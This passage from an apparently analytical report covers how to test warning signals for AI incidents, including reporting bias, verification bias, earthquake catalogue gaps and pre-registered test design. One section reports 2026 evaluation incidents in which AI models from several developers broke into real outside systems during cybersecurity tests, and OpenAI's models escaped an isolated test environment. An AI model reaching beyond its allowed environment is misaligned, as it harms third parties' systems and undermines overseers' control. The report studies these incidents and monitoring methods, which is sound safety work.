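The AIID's lack of data explains much of this low score. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and California had at least one collision in every month, so those 46 months could not match. In the other 39 months the phases matched about 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. That is somewhat better than the overall score suggests, but still weak. The monthly counts were also poorly correlated (r = 0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months in either direction produced no significant correlation.

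The two sources differ partly because of news selection and partly because they cover different events. The AIID series includes accidents outside California and Tesla crashes in which a human driver was supervising the car.

News selection is clearer in the case of the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But driving incidents in the AIID were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a surge in media coverage.

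They conclude that experts should use the database alongside their own knowledge of an industry. In their demonstration, someone reading the AIID reports could identify when Waymo and Cruise entered the California market and when Cruise left. But the researchers read the reports themselves and already had California's figures, so this was not a blind test.

### The change in deepfake incidents in 2022

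No mandatory record exists for deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 AIID deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They adjusted the monthly counts for Google searches for "deepfake" and for the availability of tools, measured by the popularity of eight open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Using an algorithm that detects lasting changes in level, they found one in March 2022, with a higher average adjusted level for the remaining 43 months.

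The date depends on the adjustments, because the unadjusted counts stayed near zero through 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. The change still appeared when the researchers varied their settings, but they always measured availability with the same eight projects. Popularity on GitHub is a rough guide to how many people make deepfakes, especially if many of them use commercial apps.

A lasting rise of this kind is drift, so it does not show that one deepfake leads to another.

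### How strongly the records cluster

Monthly counts can give some indication of clustering, because clustering raises their variance above their mean. Abraham and colleagues found a variance of 0.75 and a mean of 0.62 for driving incidents, a ratio of 1.2. Independent incidents at a constant rate would produce a ratio at least that high in about 5% of records of this length. The ratio for deepfakes was 1.85 even after adjusting for the availability of tools, which is much stronger evidence of extra variation.

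In the self-exciting model, this ratio is 1/(1 − α)², where α is the average number of incidents that each incident triggers. If triggering caused all the extra variation, α would be about 0.09 for driving incidents and 0.26 for deepfakes. These values are rough, because shared causes or drift would make the true α lower and triggering that takes longer than a month would make it higher.

Missing records can also hide clustering. Suppose incidents have a variance F times their mean, and a database records each one independently with probability r. The ratio in the recorded counts is then

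1 + r(F − 1)

With α = 0.5, F is 4. If the database records only one incident in 100, F falls to 1.03, which nobody could distinguish from a Poisson process with a few years of data. Public records that look random are therefore poor evidence that incidents are independent.

Counting news reports instead of incidents has the opposite effect. Abraham and colleagues also mention variances 12 to 14 times the mean, apparently from an analysis based on report dates. The 75 driving incidents had 565 reports, an average of 7.5 each. If incidents were independent and each produced 7.5 reports in the same month, the variance of the monthly report count would be 7.5 times its mean. Coverage also varies greatly between incidents, and a standard deviation of six or seven reports per incident would raise the ratio to between 12 and 14. News coverage alone could therefore produce what looks like severe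 clustering.

#### Daily and weekly clustering

No published study appears to have measured how AI incidents cluster by day or week, or fitted a self-exciting model at that scale. Abraham and colleagues considered a *Hawkes process*, another name for a self-exciting model, but judged the data too sparse to fit one reliably. The AIID's driving incidents occurred about 52 days apart on average, so most weeks have none.

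Late reports also mean that data for the most recent months are always incomplete. The average delay between a driving incident and a report on it was 170 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, but the average was 17 because a few reports came very late. Abraham and colleagues corrected for the missing reports by *nowcasting*, or estimating the current level from partial data, and multiplied the latest month's deepfake count by up to five. Sean McGregor, who directs the organisation behind the AIID, told a US government workshop that nowcasting is possible but "super hard" (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

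According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, the AIID continues to update its figures for past years. So a history-only forecast should use only the records that were available on its stated forecast date.

#### Forecasts of yearly totals

Yearly totals are too coarse to reveal bursts, and even their long-term trend is hard to forecast. One project fitted a Poisson regression to the AIID's yearly totals, allowing the trend to change in 2021. It then predicted each year from 2022 to 2024 using the years before it. The average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a naive baseline that scaled the average of the previous three years by recent growth.

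That advantage came entirely from 2024, when the model predicted 204 incidents, the baseline predicted 160 and the AIID recorded 215. The baseline was closer in both earlier years. Hindsight may also have helped the model, since a forecaster at the end of 2021 could hardly have known that the trend had just changed.

The project also checked a negative binomial version but did not publish the results. For 2023, the project's model predicted 120 incidents and the AIID recorded 149. A Poisson count with a mean of 120 would be that high less than 1% of the time. The Poisson distribution may be too narrow, but an error in the trend could explain the excess equally well, and three years are too few to tell which. All three yearly totals fell within the project's 90% prediction intervals, but the project had adjusted the width of the intervals to fit those same years.

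### Break-ins during security tests in 2026

Developers test whether their models can attack computer systems, usually on simulated networks. In 2026 several models entered real systems during these tests. Anthropic examined four cases involving its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had described three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026).

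| Tester and model | Occurred in 2026 | Disclosed in 2026 | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | 9 September | Test environment connected to the internet by mistake |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Between April and 23 July | 30 July | Same mistake |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Between April and 23 July | 30 July | Same mistake |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Between April and 23 July | 30 July | Same mistake |
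| OpenAI, several models | July | 21 July | Models escaped from an isolated test environment |
| UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 | July | 4 August | Testers had given the model internet access deliberately |

Infosecurity Magazine gives the date of Anthropic's last disclosure, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the date and cause of the British case. The July dates come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, an independent evaluator, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) by the UK AI Security Institute.

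Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

#### Why the disclosures came together

The six incidents in the table happened over about seven months but were disclosed within a 50-day period, partly because OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without OpenAI's announcement, these three incidents might never have been detected.

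The January incident was the earliest of the six but the last to become public. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed it. The company found it in August while collecting records for METR, then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

The disclosure of OpenAI's incident led to a search that uncovered older incidents. If an analyst dated these incidents by disclosure, they would appear as a burst starting with OpenAI's, and fitting a self-exciting model to those dates could wrongly suggest that one incident triggered another.

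#### What the incidents had in common

Anthropic's four incidents occurred over several months, but all resulted from the same type of fault, a misconfiguration that left internet access open. All four took place in tests built by the same outside partner.

The number of incidents depends on the counting rule. One of the four incidents, involving Opus 4.7, consisted of four separate runs against the same target, so an analyst could count one cause, four incidents or seven runs. The AIID's rule for variants would not group the four incidents if each model counted as a different system. Sidhu and colleagues list whether repeated failures are one incident or many as an open problem. The OpenAI and British cases had different immediate causes, so the six incidents in the table provide at most three events for a test that needs independent ones.

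### Mandatory reports

Laws that require companies to report incidents could reduce the dependence on news. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as a death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports on the most powerful general-purpose models go to the EU AI Office. For high-risk systems, the deadline is 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death and 15 for other cases.

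California's SB 53 requires a handful of developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues described both laws as existing obligations, although Abraham and colleagues had written a month earlier that the European duties were still to come. A similar law in New York takes effect in 2027. No other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

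Outsiders can't use these reports to test a warning signal, because neither law requires anyone to publish them. The European reports also go to separate authorities that have no duty to combine them.

Even with full access, many incidents would be missing. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-ins by Anthropic's models would probably not have qualified, since the company reported no injuries and found no attempt by the models to hide them.

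California's driving reports are much more useful to outsiders. They are public, cover every collision however minor, and come with mileage figures, so researchers can calculate a rate. Abraham and colleagues analysed 793 of them, over ten times the number of driving incidents they found in the AIID. This many reports may be enough to measure clustering by day or week for at least one kind of AI system.

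## How reporting bias can create or hide predictive skill

A record that misses many incidents can still give a fair test of a warning signal, as long as incidents are equally likely to be recorded whether or not an alarm is on. Suppose 200 incidents happen, alarms cover 10% of the time, and 40 of the incidents (20%) fall under alarm, a gain of 2. If every incident has a one-in-ten chance of being recorded, the record will contain about 20 incidents, four of them under alarm, so the gain is still 2.

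The missing incidents reduce statistical power. With all 200 incidents, chance would produce 40 or more hits less than once in 10,000 tries. With only 20 reported, it would produce four or more hits about 13% of the time. Constant under-reporting can therefore hide a signal's predictive skill, but it doesn't help a signal without skill pass the test.

Some kinds of incident are more likely to be recorded than others, but this need not create false skill. Fatal crashes, for example, reach public databases far more often than frauds do. If a tester estimates each system's base rate from the same record that supplies the hits, the system's recording chance affects both equally and cancels out. Similarly, Mengesha and colleagues argue that a stable bias cancels out of a trend between two periods if the method of measurement stays the same. False skill appears when incidents are more likely to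 be recorded during alarms than at other times.

### Alarms that make people look harder

An alarm gives staff a reason to search for incidents. Suppose the company's signal has no predictive skill, so alarms covering 10% of the time contain 20 of the 200 incidents, the number expected by chance. During an alarm, staff read more conversations and record half of the incidents. At other times they record only a fifth.

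| | Under alarm | Outside alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Share that reaches the record | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 36 | 46 |

A tester who sees only the last row expects 4.6 hits by chance but finds 10. The gain is 2.2 and p is about 0.014, so the signal passes the test.

With ten times as many incidents, the same error would give 100 hits out of 460 and a p-value below one in a trillion. The reverse-time test wouldn't reveal the error either. Windows of the same length placed before the alarms would contain about 20 true incidents, but only a fifth of them, or four, would be on record. The signal would therefore appear to precede incidents and not to follow them. It would also improve on a forecast of recorded incidents based only on their history, because more incidents enter the record during alarms.

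#### The reporting ratio

The size of this effect depends only on coverage, τ, and the *reporting ratio*, r. The reporting ratio is the chance that an incident under alarm is recorded, divided by the chance that an incident outside alarm is recorded. In the example, r = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

Let N be the number of true incidents and q the recording chance outside alarm. If the signal is useless, Nτ incidents fall under alarm and N(1 − τ) fall outside. The record then contains Nτrq incidents under alarm and N(1 − τ)q outside. The share of recorded incidents under alarm is

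τr / (τr + 1 − τ) = τr / (1 + τ(r − 1))

Chance would put a share τ under alarm, so dividing by τ gives the apparent gain of a useless signal:

r / (1 + τ(r − 1))

With r = 2.5 and τ = 0.1, this is 2.5/1.15, or about 2.2, as in the table. Neither N nor q appears in the result, so it doesn't depend on how many incidents happen or how few are recorded overall.

A tester usually knows the gain and wants to know whether uneven recording could have produced it. Setting the expression equal to an observed gain c and solving for r gives

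r = c(1 − τ) / (1 − cτ)

For a gain of 2 at 10% coverage, r is 1.8/0.8 = 2.25. A signal with no predictive skill would show the same gain if incidents during alarms were 2.25 times as likely to be recorded as incidents outside them. The next table gives r for other cases.

| Observed gain | Coverage 1% | Coverage 10% | Coverage 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 6 |
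| 5 | 5.2 | 9 | Not possible |

At 40% coverage the gain cannot exceed 2.5, even if every recorded incident falls during an alarm. At 1% coverage the reporting ratio that explains a gain is almost the same as the gain. Uneven recording can therefore most easily create the appearance of skill when alarms are short and rare, which are the alarms that look impressive in an ordinary test. The company's first example, with five hits out of ten at 20% coverage, would need a reporting ratio of 4.

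Ratios of 2 or 3 are plausible where someone has to search for incidents. Anthropic, for example, found three break-ins by its models only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and AI researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that AI companies that invest more in detection find more violations. OpenAI's moderation figures, which include reports from others, rose about fivefold from 2024 to 2025, nearly as fast as messages to ChatGPT. They think more investment in detection may explain this, even if harm per message was falling.

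### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Doctors may screen patients with a test such as a scan, then check for disease with a more reliable but unpleasant procedure, such as a biopsy. Because they mostly biopsy patients with abnormal scans, most of the disease they find is in those patients.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan is abnormal in 50 of 55 cases of disease, a *sensitivity* of 91%. But if patients without a biopsy have disease at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result, there are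 about 67 cases among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan's true sensitivity is 57%.

Here the reporting ratio r is 75% divided by 10%, or 7.5. The formula for a useless signal doesn't apply because the scan, unlike the company's signal, has real skill. But uneven recording multiplies the ratio of hits to misses by r whether or not a signal has skill. The true ratio is 67 to 50, or 1.33. Multiplying that by 7.5 gives 10, which is the ratio of 50 to 5 among the biopsies.

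Dividing the recorded ratio of hits to misses by r undoes the bias. The company's ten hits and 36 misses become four hits for every 36 misses, a hit rate of 10%, which is what chance would produce. This amounts to the standard medical correction, by Begg and Greenes, which assumes that only the test result influences who gets a biopsy.

The correction is imprecise because it depends on the few cases found among people with normal results. Cronin and Vickers kept the 40 biopsies in that group but varied the number that found disease. The corrected sensitivity is 77% with two cases, 87% with one and 100% with none, so one patient out of 500 can change it by ten percentage points or more.

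They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people and measured the test by its AUC, the chance that a person with the disease scores higher than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the true value in the simulation was 0.75. They then chose about a tenth of the people for biopsy, favouring those with high scores, and applied the correction. Five repetitions gave corrected AUCs between 0.55 and 0.85. The correction was right on average, but its estimates were only about as precise as those from a study of 100 people in which everyone was checked.

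An AI company would face the same problem. To estimate r, it would have to search some quiet periods as thoroughly as it searches alarm periods, and it would expect to find few incidents there. If it found none, the corrected results would imply that the signal had caught every incident.

The kind of evidence may also differ between the two groups. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* distinguishes ordinary verification bias from *differential* verification, in which some patients get a different confirming test. Differential verification can bias results in either direction. The company would have this problem if its staff confirmed incidents by reading conversations during alarms but relied on user complaints at other times.

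This problem persists in medicine even though researchers know about it. Verification bias was the most common bias in the thyroid lump studies covered by *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, because most of them had laboratory confirmation only for lumps that surgeons removed. According to the review, AI models trained and tested on those patients are likely to look better than they are.

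### Public attention as a false precursor

The share of incidents that gets recorded can rise during alarms even if nobody reacts to the alarms. Suppose news coverage of AI fraud is intense for 10% of the year. Curious users harmlessly try the tricks they have read about, and the filter flags their attempts. Journalists also look for more cases, so an incident is three times as likely to reach a public database as it would be in a quiet period. The alarms again cover 10% of the year, and half of the alarm time falls in the period of intense coverage.

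The average chance of recording an incident is 2 times the quiet-period chance during alarms and about 1.1 times outside them, so r is 1.8. The signal has an apparent gain of 1.7 even though flagged conversations and real incidents are unrelated. A tester who knew when coverage was intense could compare alarm and non-alarm periods within that time. The gain would disappear because the recording chance is the same for both.

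A single busy contributor can have a similar effect. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that one person had submitted 23% of the 657 incidents in the AIID by May 2024. If that person submitted twice as many incidents during a wave of public interest, the count could rise by almost a quarter.

Trout and colleagues describe two opposite effects of attention to AI on incident counts in the AIID. When AI attracts more interest, people submit more incidents, which creates a spurious correlation between incident counts and growth in AI use. But as AI becomes routine, a single failure is less newsworthy and more incidents go unreported. They suspect the second effect is much stronger. AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI roughly doubled from 2023 to 2025, while business spending on access to such models rose 25-fold. More reliable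 models, fading press interest or both could explain the gap.

If Trout and colleagues are right, the bias changes too much to cancel out in a comparison over several years. Suppose the chance that an incident is recorded falls from 40% in the first half of a record to 20% in the second. A useless signal would have a gain of 0.4/0.3, or about 1.3, if all its alarms came in the first half, and 0.2/0.3, or about 0.7, if they all came in the second. A modestly useful signal whose alarms came in the second half could therefore look worthless.

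### Lost aftershocks and extra reports

Earthquake records are also uneven, but mostly in the opposite direction. Just after a large earthquake, shaking from it and its larger aftershocks hides the traces of small aftershocks. Seismologists call this *short-term aftershock incompleteness*. The smallest magnitude that a catalogue reliably contains can temporarily rise by several units, according to *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California*.

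Prabowo and Petrillo (2026), in *Is Earthquake Replenishment Sufficient for Unbiased b-Value Estimation?*, use a simple formula for this threshold. After an earthquake of magnitude M, the smallest detectable magnitude t seconds later is

M + 0.9 − 1.4 log₁₀ t

For a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, the threshold is magnitude 5.6 after one minute, 3.1 after an hour and 1.2 after a day. Each aftershock also sets its own threshold, and the highest one applies, so small earthquakes are missed for longer in a busy sequence.

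An automatic alarm after every large earthquake therefore covers the period when the catalogue is least complete. Its reporting ratio is below 1, so the alarm looks less successful than it is. If it still passes the test, missing aftershocks cannot be the reason. The effect on the VAN tests must have been small, because most of them counted earthquakes of about magnitude 5, and the formula's threshold drops below 5 in under three minutes even after a magnitude 7.2 earthquake.

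An AI database may gain reports after a famous incident because journalists start looking for similar cases, as seems to have happened after the Cruise accident. An automatic alarm after each famous incident would then have a reporting ratio above 1 and look more successful than it is. The opposite bias is also possible. Mengesha and colleagues list novelty among the features that make an incident likely to reach a database, so a fifth similar case may attract less notice than the first.

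#### What seismologists do about the gaps

Missing aftershocks also distort the forecasts that a signal has to beat. *Bayesian modelling of the temporal evolution of seismicity using the ETAS.inlabru R-package* (Bayesian modelling, 2022) tested this on a simulated catalogue of 1,000 days with a magnitude 6.7 earthquake on day 500. Removing the aftershocks that a real network would have missed biased the fitted model. According to the study, this bias is too large to ignore in operational forecasting.

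In *Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting*, Mizrahi, Nandan and Wiemer (2021) estimate the missing events and the triggering model together. Earthquakes become ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so if the detection threshold is temporarily one unit too high, there should be about nine missing earthquakes for each recorded one. The method adds the missing earthquakes' expected effect to the model. In 30-day forecasts for California, the corrected model did significantly better than a standard ETAS model, especially at forecasting small earthquakes. Most of the improvement came from including small earthquakes, and that gain depended on correcting for the missing ones.

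Another approach is to fill the gaps with simulated earthquakes. Prabowo and Petrillo removed aftershocks from 500 simulated sequences and used software to replace them. The refilled catalogues had roughly the right number and pattern of earthquakes, but small errors remained in the proportion of large to small ones. Statistical methods that are insensitive to the missing events recovered that proportion directly from the incomplete catalogues.

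Refilling a catalogue does not make it suitable for testing alarms, because the software adds plausible earthquakes rather than the ones that happened. Whether those added earthquakes fall under a particular alarm is no evidence about the signal. For AI incidents, even the correction by Mizrahi and colleagues is not yet possible. It relies on earthquake sizes following a known pattern and on detection depending on how active the ground is, and nobody has a comparable formula for how many incidents journalists miss.

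### Incidents with the wrong date

A complete record can still mislead if it lists the date an incident was reported instead of the date the harm happened. Suppose a fraud happens on 1 March, victims complain to the assistant the next day, and the count of flagged conversations rises. A newspaper reports the fraud on 6 March. If the record uses that date, a seven-day alarm starting on 2 March appears to have predicted the fraud.

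Suppose 30 well-separated incidents occur over three years, and a signal rises one day after each. The alarms cover 19% of the time, so chance would produce about six hits. The signal gets no hits if incidents are dated by when the harm occurred. But if reports follow the harm by an average of five days, with exponentially distributed delays, about 18 of the 30 reports fall during alarms, so dating incidents by report makes the signal look predictive. The reverse-time test would not reveal this mistake, because it would use the same report dates.

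Long delays, by contrast, hide real warnings. If a signal rose one day before every incident and reports lagged incidents by an average of 170 days, as they do for the AIID's driving incidents, only about one of the 30 reports would fall within the seven-day alarm for its incident. The others would fall within an alarm only by chance. The AIID has a field for the incident date, so a tester can avoid both errors when that date is known.

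This problem has occurred in hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often suspect sepsis and order tests before the patient meets the formal definition. A risk score that uses those orders can rise before the official onset because a doctor already suspects sepsis.

Researchers at the University of Michigan examined a widely used sepsis prediction model from Epic, a maker of medical records software. It was 62% accurate on data from before patients met the definition of sepsis, and 53% accurate on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) compares the model's performance before tests or treatment to a coin toss. Epic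 replied that other organisations had found that the model helped patients.

A newer version of the model did better. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 198,494 hospital visits, using three definitions of sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, its AUC was 0.89. Excluding scores from after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics did not change the AUC. Excluding scores from after the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors also use when they suspect sepsis, reduced it to 0.75. The model therefore gives some warning of its own, but how much depends on which order counts as the first sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

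For an AI company, the equivalent cut-off is when anyone first noticed the problem. A rise in flagged conversations after the first user complaint may still help staff, but they could have learned the same thing from the complaint.

### Alarms that prevent their own hits

A useful alarm should help the company prevent incidents, a possibility we have ignored so far. Suppose 30 incidents would occur if nobody responded to alarms, and alarms covering 10% of the time would catch 12 of them. The signal would be excellent, with a gain of 4 and a p-value of about 0.00002. If staff responded to every alarm and prevented nine of those 12 incidents, the record would contain only three hits among 21 incidents, giving a gain of 1.4 and a p-value of 0.35.

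The signal looks worse as staff prevent more of the incidents it warns about. If they prevented ten, the gain would be 1. If they prevented all 12, the signal would have no hits, and every alarm would count as a false alarm.

A prevented incident affects the calculation in the same way as an unrecorded one. Preventing three quarters of the incidents under alarm multiplies the ratio of hits to misses by 0.25, just as a reporting ratio of 0.25 would. Prevention and increased reporting can also cancel out. If staff record incidents 2.5 times as often during alarms but also prevent 60% of them, the multiplier is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the measured gain happens to be correct.

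Machine learning researchers call a prediction that influences its own outcome *performative*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes an example from Kim and Perdomo, in which some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. When the help works, the prediction turns out wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes the same effect in hospitals that predict which patients will soon return and arrange follow-up care for them.

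A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. An alarm about AI incidents could do the same if a public warning about a new fraud method taught the method to more people. This would cause real incidents during the alarm period, and the signal would get credit for predicting harm it had helped to cause.

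#### Judging only the alarms that nobody acted on

One possible remedy is to ignore the cases in which someone intervened. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines this for medical models, where it means checking predictions only against patients who received no extra treatment. Intervention hasn't changed those patients' outcomes, but most of them had low predicted risk. Doctors' trust in a model also changes with experience, so the kind of patient they leave untreated changes too.

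Feng and colleagues show that the comparison is still valid within each level of predicted risk if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared untreated. The company would meet this condition if its staff chose which alarms to investigate by the size of the signal alone. If they also read a few conversations and dealt with the most worrying alarms, the condition would fail. The alarms left over would be the least dangerous ones, and the signal would look worse than it is.

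The second condition allows such selection but requires its effect to stay constant over time. A tester can then detect whether a model is getting worse. But the company also needs to know how good the signal was to begin with, and it can't determine that even when the bias is constant.

Hiding the predictions avoids the problem. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the software calculated a score every 15 minutes but did not show it to doctors, so the score could not change anyone's treatment. A company could test a signal this way, but it would have to ignore warnings that might be right.

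#### Counting incidents that almost happened

A company could also count prevented incidents as hits. If an alarm leads staff to close an account that someone is using to prepare a fraud, the company would log a hit instead of a false alarm. Trout and colleagues point out that published company counts of banned accounts and removed content already include both harm that may have occurred and harm that the company prevented.

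This fixes one bias but reintroduces another. Staff discover planned frauds mainly when they look for them, and they look hardest during alarms. A fraudster who gives up when there is no alarm doesn't appear in the log. If the company closes ten suspicious accounts during alarms and none at other times, it cannot tell from those numbers whether more fraud was planned during alarms or staff found more because they searched harder.

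## Designing a test for an AI monitoring signal

Suppose the company notices that its weekly count of requests refused by its filter as likely fraud rose before several frauds last year. To find out whether the count gives real warning, the company has to write down its exact predictions before the next incidents happen.

Jackson's *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction* shows how much detail this takes. Its sample prediction is that an earthquake of magnitude 6.0 or more will occur in or around California during 1996. The prediction specifies the magnitude scale, the maximum depth, the time zone and the two earthquake catalogues that will be used to judge it, as they stand on 1 July 1997. Even so, it would come true by chance 78% of the time, because about 1.5 such earthquakes happen there each year.

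### Writing down the rules

| Choice | Rule for the company's test |
|---|---|
| Signal | Blocked fraud attempts per million requests, counted from Monday to Sunday with one frozen version of the filter |
| Target | A confirmed case in which the assistant helped a user defraud someone of at least $1,000 |
| Date | The day of the first conversation in which the assistant helped with the fraud |
| Clusters | An incident joins a cluster if it uses the same method within 28 days of the previous one |
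| Alarm threshold | The level that the signal exceeded in 10% of past weeks |
| Alarm period | Seven days, starting on the Wednesday after the count closes |
| History-only forecast | A self-exciting model of past incidents that also includes user numbers and launch dates |
| End of the test | The 25th cluster, plus six months for late reports |

The main test scores only the first incident in each cluster. A betting test against the history-only forecast can use the later incidents too. The reviewers who confirm incidents should not know when the alarms occurred. They should search some weeks without alarms as thoroughly as weeks with alarms so that the company can estimate its reporting ratio.

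The company can date incidents from its own logs, but outsiders often can't. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents from public databases to company filings. For 865 of the incidents, the records didn't say when the harm started, so the researchers had to use the date under which a database listed the incident.

The gap between Sunday and Wednesday gives staff two days to respond. Without a required gap, a monitor can score well and never give advance warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with language models that sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. A detector based only on response length identified the stuck responses almost perfectly, since they all ran to the maximum length. But it could raise an alarm only at the end of a response, long after the failure had begun.

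De Negri and colleagues therefore set each monitor's threshold on separate data so that at most 5% of normal responses raised an alarm. They counted an alarm as a warning only if it came before the repetition began, and they compared the monitors with random alarms. Monitors that read the model's internal activity warned before most of the repetition in two of the three models. In the third, they mostly reacted after it had started. None of the six simpler monitors warned much more often than random alarms.

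The company should also choose the lead time in advance, because a longer one can change how many incidents a signal catches. *PrefixGuard* (2026) is a system that warns when an AI agent is about to fail a task. In tests, training it to look further ahead led to earlier warnings but didn't always help it catch more failures.

There is some evidence that a history-only forecast is a serious competitor for AI failures too. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) fitted self-exciting models to the errors of AI coding agents, then forecast 52 errors in 78 held-out working sessions. Including the earlier errors in a session raised the log-likelihood of the error times by 10 (90% interval 3 to 18). The result is provisional because they had already tried other versions of the model and their error labels were not final. It also concerns errors within a single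 session, which may cluster more than frauds by different users.

A history-only forecast has to change after each incident, when the facts may still be uncertain. Jackson recommends fixing the update rules beforehand and letting the forecast update automatically from preliminary information. Analysts can repeat the evaluation later with corrected data under the same rules.

### Why old data cannot confirm a signal

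The company chose its signal because it rose before last year's frauds, so those frauds can't also show that the signal works. Mulargia and Gasperini (1996), in *Precursor candidacy and validation*, separate a learning step, which finds a candidate precursor in past data, from a validation step, which tests it on independent data under rules set in advance. They judged that no published work soundly supported VAN even as a candidate.

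Kagan counted seven adjustable settings in the VAN group's updated rules: a minimum magnitude, a tolerance on magnitude, three alarm lengths and two distance limits. He also warned of hidden settings, such as the choice of catalogue, the region's boundaries and the start and end dates. A method is hard to validate when it has about as many settings as successes, and VAN had seven hits in Kagan's test. The VAN group denied adjusting most of its settings after the fact.

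If each of seven settings had only three plausible values, there would be 2,187 combinations. Even a much smaller search can mislead. Suppose the company has 25 past clusters and tries four thresholds and five alarm periods, adjusted so that each of the 20 combinations covers 10% of the time. A worthless signal has a 3.3% chance of scoring six or more hits under any one combination. If the combinations were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

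1 − (1 − 0.033)^20 ≈ 49%

In practice the combinations overlap, so the chance of a false success is lower than 49% but still well above 3.3%. When the company tests the winning combination on 25 new clusters, that chance returns to 3.3%. Holding back last year's data would also work if nobody had looked at it, but staff probably remember last year's frauds.

Jackson allows no adjustments or arbitrary decisions once a test has begun. The company will find this hard, because it will want to improve its filter. It can give users a better filter, but it must keep running the old one in the background to produce the signal. If it changes the signal, it has to start a new test.

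The temptation to adjust a prediction is strongest after it fails. Seismologists gave a 95% probability to an earthquake at Parkfield, California, between 1983 and 1993, but none occurred. According to Jackson, most of the scientists involved changed the prediction's settings instead of abandoning the theory behind it. They had never rigorously defined the predicted earthquake. Even a success would have been weak evidence, because the chance of such an earthquake in ten years was already 37%.

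### How many incidents the test needs

Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a signal that really works. If alarms cover a share p₀ of the time and the signal catches a share p₁ of the clusters, the normal approximation for 80% power at the 5% level is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

With 10% coverage and a true hit rate of 20%, n is about 70. The approximation underestimates n for small samples, so the table gives exact binomial figures.

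| Coverage | True hit rate | Significance threshold | Clusters needed | Hits needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.05 | 25 | 6 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.05 | 78 | 13 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.0025 | 48 | 12 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.05 | 5 | 1 |

The third row is for a company that tests 20 combinations at once and divides the 0.05 threshold among them. It needs almost twice as many clusters as a company that tests only one combination.

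These figures count independent clusters, and the company's earlier record had only ten in three years. At that pace, testing a signal with a 30% hit rate would take seven and a half years of new data, and testing one with a 20% hit rate would take 23 years. The company would replace its models many times before then, and a signal that worked for one model may not work for the next.

Severe incidents take even longer to collect. Mengesha and colleagues found three US self-harm cases for 2025. At that rate, collecting 25 would take more than eight years, even if all of them were independent.

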